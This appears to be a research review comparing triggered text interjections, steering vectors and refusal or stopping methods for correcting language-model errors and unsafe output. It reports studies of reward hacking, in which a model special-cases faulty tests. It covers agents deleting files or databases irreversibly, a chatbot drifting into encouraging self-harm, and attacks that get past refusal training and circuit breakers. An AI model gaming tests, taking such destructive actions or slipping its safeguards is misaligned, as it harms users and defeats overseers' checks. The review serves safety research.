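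### Past mistakes and new ones

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence of cascading errors. ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then made false claims to justify it. When the researchers presented those claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The models could reject most of the false claims, but had already committed to an answer when they made them.

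Sinha and colleagues tested whether mistakes cause further mistakes. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with whole numbers. On each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Qwen3-32B almost never failed on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained an error.

The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with histories in which they controlled the share of wrong totals. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they also got worse as errors increased. Using a larger model therefore reduced the accuracy lost to long contexts but didn't prevent the loss caused by earlier errors.

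Qwen3 models with thinking mode on did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

Newer agents still make mistakes in clusters. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs by agents built on models such as Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini. In software engineering, agents got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. For agents operating a terminal, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

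These figures give a rough upper limit on what stopping cascades could achieve. Let a be the error rate after a correct step and b the error rate after a wrong one. If each step depends only on the one before it, the long-run share of wrong steps is

w = a / (a + 1 − b),

which is 4.8% for software engineering and 11.2% for terminal tasks. A perfect interjection after every wrong step, which made the next step no riskier than usual, would lower these shares to 3.0% and 5.3%. That is a reduction of 37% and 53%, and the remaining errors would be new ones. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because a difficult stretch of a task can cause several mistakes in a row without any of them causing the others.

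Telling an agent that something is wrong may not be enough. Terminal agents usually noticed their mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time, so a bare warning would often give them information they already have. Software engineering agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to the poorer feedback that terminal agents get.

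Errors also accumulate in documents. According to *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content over 20 rounds of editing. The errors were sparse and severe, rather than an even loss of about 1.4% per round. This pattern would suit a selective trigger if a probe could recognise the few damaging edits.

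### Constraints stated much earlier

A model can also fail in a long context by no longer acting on something it read near the beginning. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) gave models eight formatting rules during a simulated investigation of a software fault and filled the context with descriptions of 20 extra tools. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, though it included a required incident number every time.

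Two of the other three models with detailed results showed the same pattern, while Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules. The pattern may arise because each response containing the incident number gives the model an example to copy, whereas obeying a ban leaves no visible example. Compliance with bans on more serious behaviour, such as revealing passwords, might fade at a different rate.

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on an earlier constraint at the right moment. In one scenario, a user mentions putting a cello in the boot of a taxi, talks about other things, and later says they have arrived. The model should remind them about the cello without being asked.

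When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly about the earlier fact, it answered correctly at least 98% of the time, even with 100,000 tokens of context. But its rate of unprompted reminders fell from over 90% in the shortest conversations to under 40% in the longest. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) also distinguishes between recalling a constraint and following it.

The benchmark also includes cases where the user makes another request at the crucial moment, and cases where the user has already dealt with the problem, so the model should stay silent. The table shows how often models responded correctly.

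| Model | Reminder needed | Reminder needed, plus another request | No reminder needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 22% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73% | 37% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2, no thinking | 90% | 65% | 43% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 98% | 92% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort, 40,000 tokens | 93% | 78% | 40% |

GPT-5.2 remembered far more often than the older models, but it also gave needless reminders in more than half of the cases where it should have stayed silent. Interjections that tell such a model to remember its constraints could make needless reminders more common.

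The results partly support using well-timed reminders, because the model still has the information and can give it when asked directly. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) recommends short reminders at the end of the context for a similar reason. But Zhang and colleagues did not insert reminders, and a system that did would have to recognise when to insert them.

Stopping errors from building up in long contexts may be difficult with interjections. When a system based on GPT-4.1 searched for earlier turns that resembled the latest message, overall accuracy was 52%, compared with 60% when the model had the whole conversation. The search missed earlier constraints because the crucial message often shares no words with them. A system that always kept important facts in the model's context did slightly better, at 62%. A probe might detect a connection that a text search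 misses, but if the model never makes the connection, its activations may not represent it.

Explicitly asking for a reminder at the start also helped. In tasks about changing facts, such as where the user had put something, GPT-4.1 gave the needed reminder at 40,000 tokens in 32% of cases without such a request and 81% with one. A standing instruction could therefore provide much of the benefit of interjections when a developer can predict which constraints will matter.

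### Appending a correction or removing the error

An appended correction leaves the error in the context, where it may continue to influence the model. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems and one or two wrong draft solutions, and told the models to check the drafts before writing their own solutions. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20%. On one set of competition problems, a single wrong draft lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 52% to 19%, GPT-5's from 88% to 82% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 94% to 90%. On some other problem sets, the strongest models' accuracy did not fall.

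The researchers also told the models in the prompt that the draft was wrong and warned them not to copy the draft's answer. Accuracy still fell substantially on most tasks. In a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, the models' new attempts were also structurally more similar to the wrong draft than attempts written without it. An interjection that only labels a passage as wrong could have the same weakness.

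Cleaning up the draft worked better. The table gives average accuracy for six models, calculated from the researchers' results.

| Context | Competition mathematics | PhD-level science | Code reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No draft | 59% | 55% | 69% |
| Wrong draft in full | 43% | 33% | 51% |
| Draft after the model rewrote it | 59% | 36% | 62% |
| Draft after the model filtered it | 58% | 54% | 61% |

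To filter a draft, the model first planned a solution without looking at it, then kept only the steps that seemed correct and useful. On the science questions, this worked much better than rewriting the draft, perhaps because a model that rewrites a draft is still influenced by it. Both methods at least doubled the compute required. The comparison is slightly uneven because only the runs with the full draft included an instruction to check it.

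These findings seem to conflict with the result that thinking models ignore their earlier errors, but the difference may be due to what the contexts contained. The histories in the running-total experiment contained only wrong totals, so a model could ignore them and recalculate. Cheng and colleagues supplied complete wrong solutions and told the models to read them. Like that instruction, an interjection that points to a faulty passage directs the model's attention to it.

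*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) found a related problem when users reveal what they want a little at a time. The researchers split complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user gave the model one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were on average 39% lower than when the model got the whole instruction at once. Models often guessed at missing details, answered too early and then relied on those early answers.

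The researchers tested two kinds of reminder on four of the tasks:

| How the model got the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction, all at once | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then a final turn repeating all of them | 66.5 | 76.6 |

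The final reminder contained the same information as the single list, but scores with the reminder were 14 to 18 points lower. The main difference was the conversation before it, including the model's premature answers. Starting again with a clean prompt therefore worked better than adding a reminder to a conversation that had gone wrong.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models misread what users intend rather than lack the ability to do the task. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, report that even frontier models still have the gap, but that training brought models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to 92–100% of their single-turn performance. Better training may therefore reduce the need for reminders.

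Rahman and colleagues tested six frontier models, and even the best found the first mistake in fewer than a third of failed runs, so a system often can't identify which passage to remove. It can instead delete old text without checking it for mistakes. In the running-total task, keeping only the most recent turns let models continue accurately for longer, but this works only if later steps don't need the deleted text. A system can also restart the task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a system that restarts runs predicted to fail, which reduced token use by 15 to 20% at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

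Appended text also takes up room in the context window. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their total on every turn, Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checks filled their context sooner and accuracy then collapsed faster. Thinking versions of Qwen3 barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. A selective trigger would add less text than rechecking every turn.

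### Interrupting agents

Vasudev and colleagues compared two ways of correcting agents partway through a task. When a critic model put the chance of failure above 0.6, the system either appended a warning or rolled back the latest action and let the agent try again. The system could intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 actions. The critic read text instead of activations, so the warning version resembles activation-triggered interjection only in that it inserts text.

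The table shows success rates on HotPotQA (questions that require facts from several documents), GAIA (tasks for a general assistant) and ALFWorld (simulated household chores).

| Benchmark | Agent | No interruption | Appended warning | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 51.3% | 53.3% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 67.3% | 70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7% | 38.0% |
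| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 7.9% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.3% | 15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3% | 16.6% |

Interruptions helped only on the household chores, where the agents nearly always failed without them. Only Qwen's gain from warnings was statistically clear. Rollback did better than a warning in seven of the nine comparisons, although most differences were small.

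Nearly all the harm came from interruptions at the first two steps of runs that would otherwise have succeeded straight away. A single rollback often made the agent abandon a right answer and begin an unnecessary search, which triggered more interruptions. Because the harm began so early, the experiment is better evidence about false alarms early in a run than about errors that build up over a long one.

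This experiment included random interruptions as a control, unlike the test of interjections in factual answers. On HotPotQA, Qwen succeeded 49% of the time with rollbacks at random steps and 51% when the critic chose the same number of steps. Raising the critic's threshold to 0.7 gave 54%, and allowing interruptions only after step 5 gave 53%. All were below the 57% that the agent achieved alone. With 100 questions, differences of a few points could be chance, so there is little sign that the critic's timing helped.

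More specific warnings had mixed effects. When the agent's own model wrote a warning that fitted the situation, Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA rose from 50% to 54%, but MiniMax's fell from 37% to 25%.

Even a perfect critic would have helped only modestly. If the system had rolled back actions only in runs that were going to fail, success on HotPotQA would have risen by 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always choosing the better result would have added 7 to 11 points. Rahman and colleagues got a similar benefit from a real verifier, a small model they trained to find mistakes. Using it to choose among finished runs raised success on a set of terminal tasks from 82% to 90%.

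Extra runs use more compute, however. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends comparing interventions at equal numbers of attempts. It also recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, since an accurate alarm may only be detecting hard tasks.

Choosing among finished runs also can't undo damage an agent has already done. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their collection, such as deleting files or databases, and 75% of them were irreversible. The agents acknowledged no risk in 97% of these cases, so a monitor that looked for stated doubt would rarely have fired. A probe might do better, but an interjection could prevent the damage only if it arrived before the agent acted.

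## How do interjections compare with steering vectors?

No published experiment seems to have compared interjections with steering vectors using the same trigger, model and tasks. In the closest experiment, a probe recovered answers that models had in their activations but failed to give. Writing the recovered answer into the prompt and steering the model towards it each raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average, but the two tests used different versions of the task.

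Most other experiments test steering alone or compare it with a standing instruction. Steering has worked well against general tendencies such as cheating, but its results have been mixed when used to correct particular answers.

### Adding, capping and flooring

A steering vector uses a direction v, which is a list of numbers as long as the activation h, scaled here to length 1. The projection p = v·h measures how far the activation points in that direction. A linear probe does the same calculation, so the projection can double as a probe score. There are three common ways to change it:

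- **Addition** shifts every activation by the same amount s: h ← h + s·v.
- **Capping** lowers the projection to a limit τ if it is above it: h ← h − max(0, p − τ)·v.
- **Flooring** raises the projection to τ if it is below it: h ← h + max(0, τ − p)·v.

The table applies each operation to two invented tokens, with v = (0.6, 0.8).

| Operation | Token A: h = (3, 4), p = 5 | Token B: h = (−1, 2), p = 1 |
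|---|---|---|
| Add −2 | (1.8, 2.4), p = 3 | (−2.2, 0.4), p = −1 |
| Cap at 2 | (1.2, 1.6), p = 2 | unchanged |
| Floor at 3 | unchanged | (0.2, 3.6), p = 3 |

If v represents cheating, addition changes both tokens, even though only token A has a high score. Capping changes only token A, just enough to lower its score to the limit.

### Always-on and triggered steering

Steering vectors are usually added throughout generation, so they also affect text that needed no correction. High strengths can also damage the output. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the open model OLMo to write more social events into 100 stories. The share of social events rose by 17 points at a moderate strength and 26 points at double that strength. At the higher strength, however, 8 outputs were disruptively repetitive, 5 degenerated and 7 contained no events.

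Capping and flooring have a built-in trigger, because they act only when the projection passes the limit. A separate probe can also switch steering on, just as it would trigger an interjection.

*SingProbe Technical Report* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests triggered and always-on versions of a related method, SingProbe-Med. The method runs on AntAngelMed, a medical model with 100 billion parameters. Its probes estimate whether the text is making a medical claim, whether the answer is heading towards a harmful conclusion, and whether a specific error is about to appear or has just appeared.

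When the trigger fires, the system consults a copy of the model that the researchers trained to make medical errors. For each likely next token, it calculates

new score = (1 + c) × model's score − c × error-prone copy's score,

where c sets the strength. With c = 2, a token that the model scores at 5 and the copy scores at 6 gets 15 − 12 = 3. A token with scores of 4.5 and 3 gets 13.5 − 6 = 7.5, so it becomes the favourite. This changes token scores instead of activations, so SingProbe-Med is not a steering vector, but like one it changes the output without inserting a message.

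When the method was always on, AntAngelMed's average score on two mathematics competitions fell from 66.7% to 60.0%, and its score on a test of difficult user requests fell from 52.1 to 46.2. The triggered version never fired on those tests, so it left both scores unchanged.

Cui and colleagues also limited each intervention to 64 tokens. This version turned 11.7% of wrong medical answers into safe ones, compared with 12.6% without the limit. It also spoiled 2.5% of safe answers, compared with 1.8%. The limit alone may not explain these differences, because the limited version also used a higher strength and considered more candidate tokens.

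By the same break-even rule, the 64-token version increases the number of safe answers only if the model makes more than about 22 errors for every 100 safe answers, excluding answers the graders called uncertain. One constraint is the trigger, which caught only 52% of harmful answers when its thresholds were set to allow false alarms on at most 10% of harmless ones.

### Steering a model away from cheating

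In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of steering with written instructions. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks whose tests contained deliberate errors, so it could pass only by cheating, for example by writing special answers for the faulty tests. They also gave it the original tasks to check whether the interventions made it worse at solving problems properly.

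The researchers found one direction by comparing sentences in which the model planned to cheat with sentences in which it declined to. This is a variant of the difference-in-means method that Goodfire used for its reward-hacking probes.

They found another direction by optimisation. They started with a random vector and, keeping the model's weights fixed, adjusted the vector until the steered model was less likely to write 108 sentences in which it had committed to cheating, and more likely to write replacements such as "I should not cheat here." The penalty for each token in a cheating sentence is −ln(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. This is 2.3 when p is 0.9 and 0.1 when p is 0.1.

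The text-based alternative was a specification, a list of principles against reward hacking at the end of the system prompt. The list was always in the prompt, so the experiment did not test a triggered interjection. The table shows selected results, each from 30 tasks run twice.

| Intervention | Cheated | Submitted an honest attempt | Solved the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
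| Specification in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |
| Cheating direction, capped at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| Cheating direction, capped at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Cheating direction, capped at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Optimised vector, capped at −12 | 0% | 75% | 65% |
| Optimised vector, added at strength 16 | 0% | 92% | 82% |
| Optimised vector, added at strength 20 | 0% | 95% | 72% |

Nearly every method reduced cheating, and the specification did about as well as the best steering. The difference between 2% and 0% is one run out of 60.

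The rise in the solve rate from 75% to 82% provides little evidence that steering made the model a better programmer. The difference is only four runs, and the reported 90% confidence intervals overlap widely (65–83% and 72–88%). The 82% was also tied for the best result among 20 steering settings, and a slightly higher steering strength gave 72%.

Capping the cheating direction reduced cheating to 3% or less only at limits of −8 and below, while the optimised vector reached 3% with a limit of −4. A lower limit acts on more tokens and changes them more, which removes part of the advantage of a selective method.

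The researchers also used flooring to steer the model towards the activations it had when it cited the specification, without including the specification. This worked less well, leaving cheating at 10% at best. Adding the same direction to every token reduced cheating to 3%.

Meek and colleagues doubt that the specification would work as well in longer contexts. They expect instructions to lose influence as the context fills up, when software summarises old text to save space, or when several agents receive conflicting orders. They did not test these predictions, and the specification worked in runs of up to 120 turns.

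They did test a user message that contradicts the specification, and most of the reduction in cheating disappeared. They see this as a reason to prefer steering, but they did not test steering with the same message. A triggered interjection might also keep more of its effect than the specification, because it would arrive after the user's message and close to the moment of cheating, but no one tested that either.

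### Steering towards a correct answer

Steering is harder when the model needs to produce a particular fact. *Detection Without Correction* tested steering on 500 trivia questions in seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. It took a direction that separated right answers from wrong ones and added it just before the model began its answer. None of the six strengths it tried, including negative ones, corrected a single wrong answer in any model.

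They suggest that the direction may accompany false answers without causing them, or that one push at one layer and position may be too little to change the answers. An intervention that changed many answers would probably have fixed a few by luck, so a correction rate of exactly zero suggests that the push changed few answers.

A more basic problem is that the researchers used the same steering direction for every question, so it could not specify whether the right answer was Paris or Rome. A bare instruction to recheck has the same problem.

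In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) avoided this problem by choosing a new direction for each question. Their prompts contained six noun-action pairs, 256 tokens of code-like filler, and a question about which action went with one of the nouns. The models often answered wrongly even though a probe could read the right action from their activations.

Disagreement between the probe and the model triggered steering towards the probe's answer. When they agreed, the system did nothing. The steering vector was the average activation for the probe's answer minus the average activation for the model's answer, scaled to half the length of the current activation.

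Accuracy rose in all eight models, by an average of 16.8 points. The gain ranged from 0.7 points for Qwen2.5-14B, which was already right 89% of the time, to 43 points for Pythia-1.4B. The method corrected 10 to 67% of wrong answers but made 3 to 36% of right ones wrong. Random pushes of the same size corrected only 2 to 18% of wrong answers, so the direction of the push mattered.

The researchers also tested writing the probe's answer as text in the prompt, just before the question, and running the model again. This test used the same trigger and inserted text as the full mechanism, but the text did not interrupt a partly written answer. The table compares the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for the six models included in both tests. The averages are calculated from the researchers' results.

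| Model | Triggered steering | Triggered text |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | +43.0 | +21.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | +37.0 | +35.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | +27.3 | +16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +11.2 | +13.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | +4.0 | +41.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | +2.0 | −2.7 |
| Average | +20.8 | +20.8 |

The averages match by coincidence, so they do not show that the methods are equally good. The text version used eight pairs and a shorter block of filler, and the models started from different accuracies in the two tests. Qwen2.5-7B began at 36% in the steering test and 76% in the text test, so it had much less room to improve in the text test.

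Steering DeepSeek-Coder towards the true answer, instead of the probe's guess, still repaired only 18% of its errors, so changing the activation at the chosen layer had only a limited effect on what the model said. Inserted text does not depend on choosing the right layer, because the model processes it from the first layer onwards.

Text can also mislead a model. When the researchers inserted a wrong answer in the same format, accuracy fell in all 18 runs, by an average of 9.6 points.

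These results come from an artificial task with one-word answers that were always in the prompt. When a later instruction changed one of the pairings, the probe could barely find the right answer. Both methods rely on the probe to supply the correction, so neither could then have much effect.

### Keeping a chatbot in its usual role

Capping may be better suited to problems that affect a model's whole manner. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) recorded the activations of three open models playing 275 characters, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost. It then found the direction that separates a model's normal helpful-assistant role from the other characters.

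In simulated conversations about coding and writing, the models stayed close to the assistant end of this axis. They drifted away from it in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI. Harmful answers were more common further from the assistant end.

The researchers call their remedy activation capping, but it sets a minimum, or a floor in the terms used above. They set this minimum at the 25th percentile of the projections they had recorded, close to the average for normal assistant answers. It had to act on several layers at once, 8 of the 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

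The researchers tested the method on 1,100 prompts designed to get harmful answers by assigning the model a character. The rate of harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary of the research gives the reduction as roughly 50%. The researchers chose the best of many settings using these same tests, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

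In one simulated conversation, Llama gradually took on the role of a distressed user's romantic partner and then encouraged thoughts of self-harm. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping on, the model did not do this.

The findings also suggest that an interjection might bring the model back to its normal role only until the next emotional message, because a model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message and much less on its previous position. The trigger would then have to fire again, whereas a cap checks every token.

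### Text as evidence, steering as a prior belief

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) proposes that steering and text both change a model's degree of belief in a concept, such as the idea that it is playing a certain character. In this account, steering changes the prior, which is the belief before the model takes the context into account, and text in the context adds evidence.

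They express belief as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that the concept applies divided by the probability that it doesn't. The two influences then add up:

log-odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α).

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples in the context, and b is the model's starting belief. The other constants, a, γ and α, describe how strongly the model responds to steering and to examples.

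Suppose b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 36 examples to reach even odds, because −6 + √36 = 0. With steering at m = 1, it needs only 16. With 25 examples, steering raises the log-odds from −1 to +1, and so the probability from 27% to 73%. Near even odds, a small push of either kind can change the model's behaviour suddenly, while the same push elsewhere may have almost no visible effect.

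The researchers tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model up to 128 example answers from a character with a trait such as narcissism, while steering it towards or away from that character. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour at steering strengths the researchers had not used to fit the formula.

If interjections work like these examples, each one is a single piece of evidence that the rest of the context can outweigh. This could help explain why a short warning often fails after a long, confident wrong solution. Steering and interjections should also work better together than either does alone.

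Repeated interjections would have diminishing returns. With the invented numbers, adding 12 examples raises the log-odds by 2 when there are already 4, but by only about 0.6 when there are already 100.

However, the comparison with interjections is speculative. The examples in the experiment all supported the same character, whereas an interjection contradicts the text before it. An interjection can also add information or request an action, which a single degree of belief does not capture. The formula has limits for steering too. Very strong steering no longer followed the predicted curve, steering usually worked at only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect on some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct.

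Text and steering also differ in how strongly they affect each token. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) measured how much a prompt changed a small Llama model's activations at each token. The changes were largest at sentence markers and at points where the answer could go in different directions. Ordinary steering pushes every token equally, so the paper introduces steering methods that imitate the uneven effect of a prompt.

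### Persistence, legibility, cost and side effects

An interjection can lose influence as more text accumulates, or disappear when software summarises the conversation. Meek and colleagues' doubts about the specification therefore apply to interjections too. Steering doesn't depend on earlier text, but the system has to keep applying the vector.

Brief steering can still have lasting effects, because the words a model writes while steered remain in the context. SingProbe-Med's 64-token interventions kept 93% of the repairs that unlimited ones achieved, even though the model returned to normal writing afterwards. Steering can also lose its effect while it is still active, as some models return to the original subject.

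Interjections are much easier to inspect than steering because they appear in the transcript and steering does not. Even if the operator logs the steering, the vector may be hard to interpret. Meek and colleagues used a method that lists the words most associated with a direction. Their cheating direction gave words such as "trick" and "disguise", and its opposite gave "confirm" and "correct". But the optimised vectors, which produced the best results, gave mostly unrelated words and symbols.

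Steering takes less compute than interjecting. Capping one layer takes a few thousand multiplications per token, while running a model the size of Qwen3.5-27B takes tens of billions. An interjection adds tokens that the model must process and keep in its context, and writing it can require extra runs of the model, as in Prasad and colleagues' system.

Methods that insert no text can still be slow. SingProbe-Med's probes add about 0.06 seconds to a 37-second response, but running the error-prone copy throughout raises the total to 61 seconds. Cui and colleagues estimate that the 64-token limit reduces this to 39 seconds.

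Steering can also take more work to set up than a written message. Meek and colleagues used 24 labelled runs to find their steering directions, and runs of this kind took about three hours each on one high-end processor. When they moved from programming to ordinary written questions, they had to choose new steering strengths and limits using 91 more examples. An interjection system also needs labelled data for its probe, but its designers can change the message by rewriting a sentence.

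The side effects of steering are harder to predict from the intervention itself, because a direction can represent more than its intended concept. Meek and colleagues found that steering away from cheating also pushed the model towards finishing its turn. That may have helped in their tests, where the honest response was to submit a solution that failed, but it could be harmful in a task that needs more work. Using the same direction to steer towards cheating made characters in the model's short stories lie more often, and steering away from it made them somewhat more honest.

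Stronger steering can also make the output worse. On 309 written questions, the most effective optimised vector reduced cheating from 42% to 6% but raised the share of degenerate answers from 4% to 11%. At a slightly lower strength, cheating was 12% and degenerate answers were 6%.

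## How do interjections compare with refusing or stopping?

A system can abandon an answer instead of correcting it. It can refuse before the model writes anything, stop the model partway through, or discard the text and have the model start again. Stopping doesn't depend on the model fixing its own mistake, but the user loses the rest of the answer. That loss is reasonable when the request is dangerous but excessive when the model has only got a date wrong.

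Most chat models learn to refuse only in the first few words of an answer, so refusing at the start is not enough. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) wrote the openings of harmful answers and let the models continue. After 25 tokens of harmful text, refusal rates fell from nearly 100% to below 10%.

### Blocking when a probe fires

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Like text interjections, the system is triggered by the model's activations, but it doesn't insert text to correct the model.

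A linear probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations as the model writes. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, based on the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange. The system then combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Suppose the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3. The final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, so with a cut-off of 0 the answer would continue, even though the probe's score alone is above the cut-off.

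The researchers ran the system on real traffic throughout December 2025 without letting it block anything. It would have refused 0.05% of queries. Some of those were presumably dangerous, so the rate of needless refusals would be even lower. An earlier system had refused 0.38%. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, so blocking everything the probe flagged would have meant about 110 times as many refusals as the full system.

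This design used about one-fortieth of the compute needed to have a Haiku-sized classifier read every exchange. Two intermediate designs refused slightly less traffic (0.036% and 0.038%), but they used more compute and were easier to attack. Testers spent over 1,700 hours trying to defeat the final system. They found one serious vulnerability but no single method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

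The mistakes of the probe and the second classifier also overlapped less than those of two separate text classifiers. This partly supports the assumption in the earlier false-alarm calculation that a probe and a reader make unrelated mistakes.

A block can affect later answers too. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers to remove or rephrase the refused turn, or clear the conversation, because otherwise the refusals will continue. An interjection lets the conversation go on but usually leaves the flagged text in the context.

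### Circuit breakers and the reset token

Two methods from 2024 trained models to break off harmful answers themselves. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, fine-tuned models so that harmful text would disrupt their internal processing. On harmful examples, the training penalty was

max(0, cos θ),

where θ is the angle between the original model's activation and the modified model's. The penalty is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A second penalty kept activations on ordinary text close to the originals.

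The researchers compared this method with probes that stopped the answer and replaced it with a refusal. They set the probes' thresholds so that all the methods refused about the same number of harmless requests. The table shows average attack success over five tests, one of which used harmful requests with no attack.

| Method | Mistral 7B: attacks that succeeded | Mistral 7B: harmless requests refused | Llama 3 8B: attacks that succeeded | Llama 3 8B: harmless requests refused |
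|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 80.6% | 2.0% | 32.6% | 2.2% |
| Linear probe, then stop | 19.0% | 3.6% | 9.0% | 6.2% |
| Small neural network probe, then stop | 14.3% | 3.6% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 11.2% | 3.4% | 3.1% | 6.2% |

Stopping on a probe's alarm therefore provided most of the benefit without changing the model. But the attacks were not designed to evade the probes, so an attacker who tried to evade them might succeed more often. Circuit breakers also proved weaker than they first appeared. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) broke them in every case by altering the numbers that represent the input tokens, though ordinary chatbot users cannot do this.

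In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang et al. (2024) trained models to write a special reset token when an answer became unsafe. The user sees only what comes after the token, but the discarded text stays in the model's context while it writes the new answer. The token therefore works somewhat like an interjection that the model itself triggers.

This training reduced unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B from about 5% to 1.5%. The model reset in half of its answers to the safety test prompts, so many of the resets were probably unnecessary, but it almost never reset on ordinary tasks. Unlike an unnecessary refusal, an unnecessary reset still lets the user get an answer after a delay. Resetting slowed the system only slightly. Users waited about one second longer for the first visible word, and the system produced 12% less useful text per second.

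Later methods discard less text. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) argues that discarding pages of text because of one toxic phrase is wasteful, and has the model go back to a chosen point instead. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model names the type of violation and how far to go back. Both resemble interjection systems that replace a faulty passage. These backtracking methods may work less well for factual mistakes, since Zhang, Chi and colleagues note that unsafe text is often easier for a model to recognise than a hallucination or a reasoning error.

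### Safety reminders in place of a refusal

A system can also respond to a dangerous request by reminding the model about safety. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six open models that reason about images and text. It used a separate model, Llama Guard 3, as the trigger instead of a probe. Llama Guard 3 scored the text of each reasoning step from −1 to 1. If a step scored below 0, the system rejected it, inserted "Wait, think safely" and had the model write the step again.

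The table compares this method with two others that have no trigger. The accuracy figures come from MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with images.

| Method | Attacks that succeeded | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 44.0% | 63.5% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.1% | 54.4% |
| Fixed safety sentence at the start of the reasoning | 31.8% | 60.9% |
| Triggered "Wait, think safely" | 5.3% | 63.5% |

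The triggered reminder did much better than the fixed sentence, although their wording differed and only the triggered method rejected unsafe steps. Rejecting steps without adding the reminder was not enough, since the safest of up to 20 new steps still scored as unsafe. Two attempts were enough when the researchers added the reminder.

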